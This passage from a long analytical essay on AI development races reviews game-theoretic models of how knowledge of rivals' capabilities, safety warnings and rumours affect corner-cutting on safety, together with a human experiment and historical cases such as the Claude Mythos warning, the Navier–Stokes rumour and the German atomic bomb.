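In this model the highest score wins even if it is higher by only a millionth, which makes a close race extremely dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology, with capability, safety and enmity defined much as before. A state's performance k is its capability minus its safety level, and its chance of winning is:

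P(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ)/(exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))

The number m measures decisiveness, which is how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race. A state that is ahead by 0.1 has a 50% chance of winning if m is 0, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100% and the results approach those of the earlier model.

Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for the no-information and private cases, except where there is no risk. For the public case, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than an extremely indecisive one. In their simulations, though, the risk rises steeply over most of the range between those extremes.

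Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. If the states learn that they are far apart, neither has much reason to take risks. If they learn that they are nearly level, each can improve its chances by cutting corners and expects the other to do the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. In their plotted example, with a range of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. The no-information case is never riskier than the private one.

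The case of two states that know they are equally capable shows why decisiveness, m, matters so much. If both start at the same safety level s, a state that cuts its own level by ε raises its chance of winning by mε/4. This adds mεes/4 to its expected payoff, where e is enmity, but the lower safety subtracts ε/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway. The equilibrium safety level is therefore 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity 0.9, it is 0.11 when m is 20, 0.37 when m is 6 and 0.74 when m is 3. A state that knows only its own capability responds less sharply to changes in decisiveness, because it has to allow for every rival it might face, and most of those are not equally capable. As decisiveness falls, the public race therefore becomes safer faster than the private one.

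A decisiveness of 6 is quite high. If one of two equally capable, fully cautious states gave up half its precautions, it would win 95% of the time. An AI developer is unlikely to gain that much by halving its safety work, especially since luck and new ideas also affect who leads. Even extreme decisiveness does not always mean that openness raises the risk. For the range and enmity in the plotted example, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% in both the private and the public case. Openness does much more harm in the five-team example, which a two-state model cannot reproduce.

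Decisiveness may also change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in a new field, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end, when the remaining steps are clear. They conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is better early on and private knowledge is better later, and they interpret several historical races this way. On this view, a research group that has published comparisons of developers for years without doing harm cannot assume that continuing is safe.

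In the model, the risk of disaster rises when the loser can also cause one, as it could if several developers tested powerful systems before anyone had won. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it invests less in safety. This happens in all three information cases. The risk also rises when a state's rival cares less about disaster, because the more careful state cuts corners in response.

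### What newer models change

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also consider market structure and each firm's resources. They identify a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can raise or lower the chance of catastrophe, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

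UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Rivals won't respond this way to a promise they can't check, so this kind of restraint requires some strategic information about what the firm is doing.

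*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for a catastrophe whose harm outweighs the value of winning. In its model, two states each choose either to pause, which is completely safe, or to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both race when they are nearly level and catastrophe doesn't seem too harmful, and both pause when it seems harmful enough. In between, both may be willing to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

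This last possibility is a problem for the idea that revealing a large gap calms a race. In the earlier models, a laggard that learns it is far behind has little reason to take risks. Roussel and colleagues find that it may instead take advantage of the leader's caution. The main finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), stated in its title, also counts against the calming effect. A laggard that learns it is far behind could plausibly give up or become desperate, and the size of the gap alone doesn't determine which.

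Roussel and colleagues also find that states are more likely to race when they are confident about what it takes to build superintelligence. Moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational in more cases, because a state that sacrifices safety might still fail to win. States also have more reason to pause when they think losing control would be worse. News that a developer has found a reliable route to superintelligence could therefore encourage racing, while news that it cannot control its systems could discourage it, even if both came from the same internal report.

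### When competitors can respond to each other

In all these models the competitors choose once, so they can use information to decide how hard to compete, but they cannot reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face a constant risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves so that capability never gets ahead of safety.

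Pacing can last if each firm expects that its rival will notice as soon as it starts racing, and will then race too. But firms can see only the models that their rivals have deployed. If a model stays hidden for a time L before deployment, a firm that secretly races can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices, and it will keep that lead even if the rival then races too. Cheating therefore becomes more profitable the longer models stay hidden.

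How much concealment the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. Suppose that safety advances at half the top speed, and that for each year of racing a firm's own profits grow at a rate of 30% while its rival's shrink at a rate of 25%. Firms discount future profits at 10% a year. If the threat of disaster is the same however far capability is ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh's equations give these limits:

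| Disaster rate while capability is ahead of safety | Longest concealment at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | Pacing cannot last |
| 3% a year | About 6 months |
| 5% a year | About 2 years and 7 months |
| 10% a year | About 9 years |
| 15% a year or more | Any length |

These inputs are illustrative, but the pattern is general. When the danger is low, the firms race however much they know about each other. When it is very high, they can pace themselves even if they know little about each other's latest work. In between, they can pace themselves only if they know enough about that work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR. This would make pacing possible in more cases but would not guarantee it. However briefly firms can conceal their progress,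 both racing remains an equilibrium, because neither wants to be the only one holding back.

The result is compatible with the argument that knowledge of rivals is dangerous, because the information is used differently in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team learns how capable its rivals are and uses this to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns whether its rival has kept to a shared pace. The same measurement of an unreleased AI model could be used either way. It would be more likely to help if the developers had already agreed on a pace, and more likely to do harm otherwise.

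Even information about a rival's conduct can do harm when trust is low. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can stop developing but cannot restart. Each gets richer as its own technology improves and poorer as its rival's improves. The threat of disaster ends only when both have stopped, and a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay.

In one example, stopping together immediately is worth 10 times a firm's current rate of profit, and racing forever about 1.2 times. A firm that stops alone gets only about 0.7 times if its rival never finds out. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 units of time on average to reach its rival, stopping alone isn't worthwhile, and both firms may race until a disaster happens. If the news travels faster, a firm that is sure its rival is rational would do better to stop, because the rival will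 soon see this and stop too.

Suppose now that each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise the rival will never stop. When news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, two rational firms could still both stop at once. Between about 2.3 and 0.6 units, they always race to disaster. Below about 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile and there is again a chance of avoiding disaster. In a version revised that August, Fudenberg and Koh explain that faster news makes a firm more willing to stop first, but also makes it less risky to keep going until the rival has definitely stopped. If both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore be worse than no improvement, while a large one may be better than either.

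### From the models to advice

The result that ignorance is safest has little practical use, because it requires developers not to know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues defended this assumption in 2013 on the grounds that organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. Developers still don't know exactly how capable a system must be to give its owner a decisive lead, but they test their models on public benchmarks, which show each of them roughly where it stands. In the model, that knowledge is enough to remove the safety benefit of ignorance. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise treat the no-information case as a lower limit on what real competitors know.

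The realistic choice is between private and public information, and AI developers are already somewhere between the two. Anyone can test a released model, but its developer may keep a stronger one to itself. A leak about the stronger model would make the race more public, but it might reach only one rival, and the leader might not know that it had. The race models don't cover this case, because they make each kind of information available either to everyone or to no one. The games of Mattsson and colleagues show that it can matter a great deal whether a competitor knows what its opponent has learned.

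The disaster formulas also average over every possible gap between the teams, but someone deciding whether to release a fact usually knows the gap. In the earlier example of two teams with enmity 1 and a range of 2, a leader that has a capability of 1.5 and knows nothing about its rival has a safety level of 0.75, so the risk is 25%. If it then becomes public that the rival's capability is 0.3, the lead is 1.2 and the leader can be completely safe. If the rival's capability is instead revealed to be 1.3, the lead is only 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. The decision to publish should therefore depend on the actual gap rather than on the average risk of 42%.

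A policy of announcing only large gaps would still reveal small ones, because competitors would infer them from silence, as happened to the adviser in Mattsson and colleagues' second game. The policy also relies on laggards giving up when they learn that they are far behind, which Roussel and colleagues' model makes doubtful.

The static models leave out many of the ways competitors influence each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses Armstrong and colleagues' model to study a commitment to share the profits of AI, lists some of them: advertising, lobbying, collaboration, disclosing information, monitoring, rewards, and punishments. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. If an agreement would reduce the risk by more than secrecy does, hiding capabilities could be a mistake even where their formulas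 favour it. Other models, including *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), deal with a developer that chooses what to disclose.

Enmity and decisiveness are also difficult to measure, and the advice can change with either. Ord expects that the leading companies may change before transformative AI arrives, which suggests that a small lead today is not very decisive. Yet a company that thinks the first superintelligence will decide the outcome may have high enmity even if the lead changes often. Developers act on their own beliefs about enmity and decisiveness, and strategic information can change those beliefs too. A forecast that makes progress look predictable could make a lead seem more decisive without revealing anyone's capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the risk in this way.

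The models concern what competitors know and include no funders, regulators or research institutes, so they attach no danger to such a group learning something and keeping it private. If METR measures a hidden lead and tells one official, and no developer's beliefs change, the models give no reason to expect a more dangerous race. That changes only if a developer learns of the finding or infers it from the official's actions. Whether the race then becomes more dangerous, and by how much, depends on what that developer already believed.

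## Do warnings and news of progress make rivals speed up?

In the race models, what competitors know is fixed from the start, but real developers control much of what their rivals know, and they sometimes have good reasons to reveal what they have built. If a new AI model can break into widely used software, the software's maintainers need a warning so they can fix it. But rivals will hear the warning too, and may conclude that the developer who gave it has pulled ahead.

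Haotian Ding of Renmin University of China models this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, dated November 2026. Laboratory A tests its model and may find proof that the model is dangerous. A also knows whether its project is "advanced", meaning it has reached a technical milestone but its rival, laboratory B, could still catch up. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, though any project can produce them. If A has proof, it can publish a warning or stay silent. It cannot publish a false warning, and a true one contains no direct information about its progress. Defenders respond to a warning by repairing software or restricting access. B then either keeps to its schedule or speeds up, which Ding calls pursuit.

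A warning gives B two pieces of news that pull in opposite directions. The proof of danger makes haste look riskier, because B would also suffer in an accident. The hint that A has advanced makes catching up more valuable. B's gain from speeding up is v_H if A is advanced and a smaller amount, v_L, if it isn't. The cost is c, plus h when the danger is confirmed. After a warning, B gains by speeding up if it thinks the probability that A is advanced is higher than

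u = (c + h − v_L)/(v_H − v_L)

If speeding up is worth 10 against an advanced laboratory and nothing against any other, and costs 5 in total, then u is 0.5.

A gains b from publishing a warning, which includes better protection against an accident and any subsidy or other reward. Preparing the warning costs k, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and C. If B speeds up, A loses K_H if it is advanced and K_L if it isn't. K_H is larger because an advanced laboratory has a valuable lead to lose. If B speeds up after a fraction x of warnings, A publishes only if k is below b − Kx, where K is K_H or K_L. A laboratory therefore reports a share (b − Kx)/C of its dangerous findings. Advanced laboratories stay silent more often than others with the same proof of danger.

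### More warnings and more pursuit

Suppose 60% of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories, so the probability q that A is advanced given such a finding is 0.6. Suppose also that u = 0.5, the losses are 2 and 1, C = 10, and a warning brings a return of 2.

If B ignored warnings, both kinds of laboratory would report 20% of their dangerous findings. Advanced laboratories would then send 60% of the warnings, so B would do better to speed up. But if B sped up after every warning, no advanced laboratory would send one, and warnings would give B no reason to speed up. In equilibrium, B speeds up after half of the warnings, advanced laboratories report 10% of their dangerous findings, and the others report 15%. Out of 1,000 dangerous findings, 600 come from advanced laboratories and lead to 60 warnings, while the other 400 also lead to 60. A warning therefore has a 50% chance of coming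 from an advanced laboratory, which leaves B indifferent between speeding up and waiting.

Now suppose a regulator adds a subsidy that raises the return to 3. If B still responded to only half of the warnings, advanced laboratories would send 120 and the others 100. B would then think each sender was probably advanced, so it would speed up after every warning, and many advanced laboratories would go back to withholding theirs. The balance returns when B responds to 75% of warnings. Advanced laboratories then report 15% of their dangerous findings and the others 22.5%, so each group sends 90 warnings.

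The subsidy has raised warnings from 120 to 180 and the number of times B speeds up from 60 to 135. Yet B still thinks a warning has a 50% chance of coming from an advanced laboratory. An official who checked the published warnings would find them as accurate as before and no more likely to come from advanced laboratories, and could easily miss that the race had become faster. B's belief stays exactly the same only because B has a single threshold. When Ding allows rivals to differ in how much they lose by speeding up, a subsidy also raises the belief slightly, but rivals still speed up more often as warnings increase.

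In the model, B responds to a fraction b/b† of warnings, up to a maximum of 1, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u)

In the example, b† is 4, so a return of 4 or more makes pursuit certain. The formula applies only when q is greater than u. Otherwise, the proof of danger outweighs the hint of progress, and B keeps to its schedule after every warning.

There is some evidence from the drug industry that competition makes firms keep test results to themselves. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* reports that when a competitor's drug won approval, a firm became 13% less likely to report the results of its clinical trials. This doesn't test Ding's more specific prediction that the leaders disclose the least.

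### When warnings still reduce the risk

Ding also asks whether B's pursuit cancels out the benefit of warning defenders. It does not if A benefits from warning only through a lower risk of an accident that would hurt both laboratories. Preparing the warning takes resources and may lose A part of its lead, so A will publish only if it expects the defenders' work to reduce the accident risk by more than the pursuit increases it. On average, voluntary warnings therefore make an accident less likely than if nobody could send them.

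The guarantee holds only if A gets no outside reward for sending a warning. Subsidies, good publicity and legal protection can make it worthwhile for A to send a warning that raises the risk. The guarantee can also fail if the defences mainly protect A's customers while B's haste endangers other people, whose losses A may not count.

Ding illustrates this with defences that reduce the accident probability by 3 percentage points and pursuit that adds 4, and with a laboratory that values avoiding an accident at 25. Defence alone then gives A a return of 0.75 from warning, and anything above that has to come from a subsidy. Putting these figures into the earlier example gives:

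| Return from warning | Advanced laboratories' findings reported | Other laboratories' findings reported | Warnings followed by pursuit | Accidents per 10,000 dangerous findings, compared with no warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no subsidy) | 3.75% | 5.6% | 19% | 10 fewer |
| 1.5 | 7.5% | 11.25% | 37.5% | 13.5 fewer |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 50% | 12 fewer |
| 3 | 15% | 22.5% | 75% | No change |
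| 4 | 20% | 30% | 100% | 24 more |

A small subsidy helps here because A ignores the harm an accident would do to everyone else and so warns too rarely, but a large subsidy does more harm than good. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, by Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, studies a different setting, in which firms compete to be the first to invest in a risky project. It also finds that a moderate subsidy for disclosure is best when firms choose their own disclosure policies, and it warns that promoting disclosure uniformly may backfire, especially when competition is severe.

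The guarantee doesn't cover a research group that publishes a developer's dangerous finding without its consent. Such a group has no lead to lose, so its decision to publish doesn't show that the benefit outweighs the harm from pursuit. B would also no longer have a reason to discount what the warning implies about A's progress. If outsiders published every dangerous finding, B would know that 60% came from advanced laboratories and would speed up every time. With the figures in the table, each publication would raise the accident probability by one percentage point. Even forced publication would be worthwhile if pursuit added less risk than defence removed, but nobody has measured either quantity for AI. Ding also considers confidential reports to defenders, which reduce pursuit by keeping the news from B.

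### News that discourages a rival

Ding assumes that B can still catch up. If A's lead were too large to overcome, news of it would make speeding up less valuable to B, and A would have a reason to advertise its progress. Ding cites two 2026 papers on this possibility. Kocourek and Kováč work out when revealing a breakthrough discourages a rival from continuing its research. Shao and colleagues study milestones that show both that a project is feasible and that the leader is further ahead. They find that firms disclose these milestones when the news discourages rivals more than it encourages them.

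An earlier paper, *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021), explains why the effect depends on the rival's position. It models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. At every moment, each firm chooses how much effort to make. More effort brings the next breakthrough sooner, but the cost rises with the square of the effort. When the firms can see each other's progress, a firm with no breakthrough works less hard after its rival makes one, while a firm that already has one works harder.

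The size of these effects follows from Kocourek's equations. If the firms care equally about present and future money, and effort is measured in units of the patent's value divided by the cost parameter, the results are:

| A firm's own breakthroughs | Effort if its rival has none | Effort if its rival has one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| One | 0.38 | 0.67 |

A firm that learns of its rival's first breakthrough therefore cuts its effort by about 30% if it is now behind, and raises it by about three-quarters if the two are now level. A firm that has just made a breakthrough wants its rival to know about it when the rival is still behind and likely to stay behind. Kocourek finds that firms reveal breakthroughs immediately when research is difficult, because the rival will probably need a long time to catch up. They never reveal them when research is easy, and at intermediate difficulty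 each firm would prefer the other to reveal first.

Drug research again provides some evidence. Zhang, in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, used the public register of clinical trials to see how companies responded when a competitor announced a new trial. They invested less after announcements by strong rivals and more after announcements by weak ones. The discouraging effect of strong rivals was larger in fields where trials usually succeed. These are real investment decisions, but the companies did not face the risk that one competitor could cause a disaster for all the others. A drug company can also switch to another disease, whereas a company whose whole business is advanced AI has fewer alternatives.

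The same models suggest that developers will hide more as the stakes rise. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) finds that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing intermediate breakthroughs. This slows innovation because others can't build on them. The paper treats the slowdown as a drawback, though some delay might be welcome for a dangerous technology.

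In Kocourek's model, firms choose only how hard to work. They have no safety measures to give up, so a firm that gets discouraged does no harm. In an AI race, a developer that has fallen behind could instead gamble on a faster, less careful approach, as the laggard does in Roussel and colleagues' model. Experiments can at least show whether people prefer to slow down or gamble when the rules allow both.

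### People in a simulated race

In July 2026 Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han reported such an experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, paired them up and asked each to play a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. The safe option moved a player forward by one step and the unsafe option by one and a half. Each round also paid a small number of points, which depended on both choices:

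| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or both got 50 if they tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no risk of a setback and kept the points from the rounds.

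Two players who always chose the safe option would expect about 59 points each. If both always chose the unsafe option, they would each expect about 61 with the 10% ceiling, 27 with the 60% ceiling and 7 with the 90% ceiling. Participants in all three groups still chose the unsafe option often.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to be more careful with a ceiling of 90% than with one of 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict how often they chose the unsafe option, but it didn't. They added the group with the 10% ceiling after the first results didn't fit their model.

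They then looked for other patterns and found that, among people who had just played safe, the odds of switching to the unsafe option were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. This was the clearest result, but part of it may reflect differences between pairs. In another regression that allowed each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the estimate was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

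The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen the safe option, a player who was one step further behind had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing the unsafe one. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048) in a regression that controls for each player's first choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) in one that doesn't. For players who had just chosen the unsafe option, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore gives only slight support to the idea that people become reckless when they learn they are losing.

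Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations do not show that one move caused the next. Every participant could also see the rival's last choice, points, accumulated risk and progress, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without this information. Participants' risks affected only themselves, whereas a disaster caused by advanced AI could harm the rival and everyone else.

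The two researchers also contributed to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026), which gave seven language models the same two-player game and added races with three to five players. Before interpreting the models' choices, the team tested whether they understood the game. Some could recall the rules well but were poor at keeping track of the race or calculating what a choice was worth. Giving a model correct arithmetic, or changing the labels it had to use for its answers, could change its later moves even though the rules stayed the same.

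Some models chose the unsafe option about equally often but responded quite differently to a rival's move or to falling behind, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. These results make it hard to justify using language models in place of people to study how competitors respond to news, since a change of wording could reverse the apparent effect. They neither confirm nor undermine the findings from human participants.

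### The Claude Mythos Preview warning

Anthropic gave the best-known public warning by an AI developer on 7 April 2026. It announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, but gave access to a group of partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair the flaws first.

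The warning helped defenders. One of the flaws had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security, and the system's maintainers had repaired it by the time of the announcement. But Anthropic told competitors much more than the laboratory in Ding's model does. It published benchmark results and reported that its AI model scored higher than any other yet developed on a variety of programming tasks, so rivals did not have to infer its progress from the warning. Two of the launch partners, Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models, so some of the defenders were also competitors.

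A week later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was expanding a programme for security professionals to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The most trusted users would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model trained to refuse fewer security requests. In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2026) called it "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos", which is a natural reading given the timing.

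OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Anthropic. It traces the programme to February, two months before the Mythos warning, and presents the expansion as preparation for more capable models that OpenAI expected to release over the next few months. OpenAI's public statements don't show whether it planned the whole step before 7 April or brought the date forward by a few days or weeks.

It is also unclear whether the expansion counts as pursuit. Ding advises anyone studying such cases to compare a rival's actions with the computing and release schedules it had already set, and to distinguish a push for greater capability from wider access for defenders. GPT-5.4-Cyber gave defenders more freedom to use a model that OpenAI already had. Starting a training run early or shortening safety tests would be much better evidence of a dangerous response, but neither company has published its schedules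 in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether it did either.

OpenAI did catch up at least partly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) notes that some sceptics had pointed to GPT-5.5, which performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. But OpenAI might have caught up even if there had been no warning. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found Mythos Preview to be a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. If OpenAI was going to reach this level by the summer anyway, the warning helped defenders and did little harm. To find out, a researcher would need to see OpenAI's release plans, including dates, as they stood on 6 April.

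### The Navier–Stokes rumour

A case from September 2026 provides much stronger evidence of a response to news, because the company that responded has described it. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and whether their solutions can break down was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September its staff heard rumours that two of these problems had been solved. "Inspired by these rumors" and by a sharp improvement in a new internal model, they set out to try the model on all the open Millennium problems and a few others.

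The response was fast and expensive. About 100 AI agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the unforced version of the Euler problem, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents working at once and produced a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to put the proof into a form a computer could check. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

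The rumour was also partly wrong. OpenAI later traced it to a collaboration between Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had solved a different version of the Euler problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid, but they had not solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI learned this only after completing its own proof, when it contacted them to offer a joint announcement. But a correct account of their result might not have calmed anyone, because OpenAI would have learned from it that the more famous problem was still open and that a promising method existed.

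OpenAI's account is good evidence that the rumour helped to start the effort, because the company volunteered this and had little reason to invent it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives the same starting date and explanation, but relies on OpenAI for both. The account doesn't show how much of the effort was due to the rumour. OpenAI's second reason is its new model, which it had been training since 28 August. A company with an unusually capable new model would probably have tried it on famous problems before long, so the rumour may have brought the effort forward by only weeks.

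Buckmaster told Scientific American that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem, and alleged that it turned to versions with an outside force after learning of the pair's work. OpenAI reports that it assigned separate groups of agents to the official versions of the problem, with and without such a force, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. In Buckmaster's account the news redirected an existing project, while in OpenAI's it helped to launch a new one. In both accounts the company changed what it worked on within days of hearing about a competitor, but neither shows that it would otherwise have done nothing.

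OpenAI made Navier–Stokes its main target despite believing that Alpöge and Buckmaster had a proof, and it still believed this when it finished, though going by Kocourek's model, news of a rival's success should discourage a competitor that is behind. The rumour of a proof may have mattered more as a sign that AI could now solve such problems, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard. OpenAI also had little to lose by coming second, because it wanted to test and demonstrate its model and did not intend to claim the prize.

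The rumour also made the other side hurry. Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster had planned to spend longer making their AI-generated proofs readable, but felt they had to publish sooner once word of their progress had reached OpenAI. They released their results just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, calling it "AI slop". A computer had already checked the proof, so the haste made the paper harder to read but didn't make the result less reliable. A developer testing a dangerous AI system has no equivalent safeguard that would still work if it rushed everything else.

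There is no sign that OpenAI reduced its precautions to go faster. It reports that it kept the same monitoring and isolation it uses whenever it evaluates its most capable models, though the only evidence for this is its own account. The company also did not have to begin a new training run, because it could redirect agents and computing power it already had. This made pursuit unusually easy, and a rival that had to build a stronger model before responding would need far longer than five days.

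The case also came to light because the effort succeeded. Companies have no reason to announce that they ignored a rumour, or that they spent a few days on a problem because of one and failed. Navier–Stokes shows that even inaccurate, second-hand news can help set off a large and rapid response, but not how often this happens.

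## What happened when states learned or misjudged a rival's progress?

Outsiders know how OpenAI responded to the Navier–Stokes rumour mainly because the company chose to describe it. Historians of the twentieth-century nuclear and space races can compare what a government believed about its rival with what the rival was doing.

### The German atomic bomb

Many of the scientists in the United States and Britain who first called for an atomic bomb feared that Nazi Germany was already building one. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, dates the peak of this fear among American scientists to mid-1942. That June Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory working on the bomb, warned that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, they could drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs would be ready. Compton had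 no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his colleagues. His warning also helped him argue for faster work. At about this time the United States moved from research to production.

Meanwhile, Germany decided not to make the bomb a priority. Its experts thought that a bomb would take immense resources, which the country could hardly spare, and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either. Germany felt little urgency partly because it underestimated the Americans, who were hurrying because they overestimated Germany. This is perhaps the best historical example in favour of secrecy, since news of the American programme might have changed Germany's decision, though Germany would still have had few resources to spare for a bomb.

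By the end of 1943, British intelligence had correctly concluded that the German nuclear programme was making no real progress. It had a spy at a German scientific publisher, could easily account for the movements of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the factories that an atomic bomb would need. It shared this conclusion with the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the bomb. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, replied in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but that he couldn't accept this as final while some reports remained unexplained.

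In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he described the race to some of them in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that searched captured German sites, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves was not fully convinced until the Allies had seized Germany's nuclear materials and scientists the following spring.

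The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist Wellerstein names as having left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, once this became clear. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, written 40 years later, he recalls that the head of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted he tell nobody why he was leaving, so he let people think he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues couldn't follow his example because they didn't know his real reason. But most of them had probably also realised by then that Germany would not be the target, and CERN Courier reports that few questioned whether to continue.

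Rotblat's colleagues most often told him that they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. The project had also taken on new purposes. Rotblat remembered Groves saying in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviet Union. By the time the good news about Germany arrived, the programme no longer depended on the fear that had started it.

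Earlier news might have made more difference. Albert Einstein, who had helped to raise the alarm, later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. (Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this as a letter to President Roosevelt, but they cite a 1947 issue of *Newsweek*, and Roosevelt died in 1945.) But nobody could have told Einstein this in 1939, because the Germans did not make their decision about the bomb until 1942.

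Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that uncertainty about Germany led the project to put speed ahead of safety. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this to be improbable, but he and others still worried until the first test. Fear of Germany may explain why the project hurried in 1942, but not why it accepted this risk in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

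### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The Soviet Union learned far more about the Manhattan Project than Germany did. In *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Guive Assadi draws on Wellerstein's later work to describe three aims of the project's secrecy: to keep the bomb secret from the enemy, from wartime allies such as the Soviet Union, and from Congress and the American public. Only the second aim failed, as the Soviet Union, which would become the United States' next rival, received about 10,000 pages of technical material. American legislators who might have questioned the programme knew almost nothing about it.

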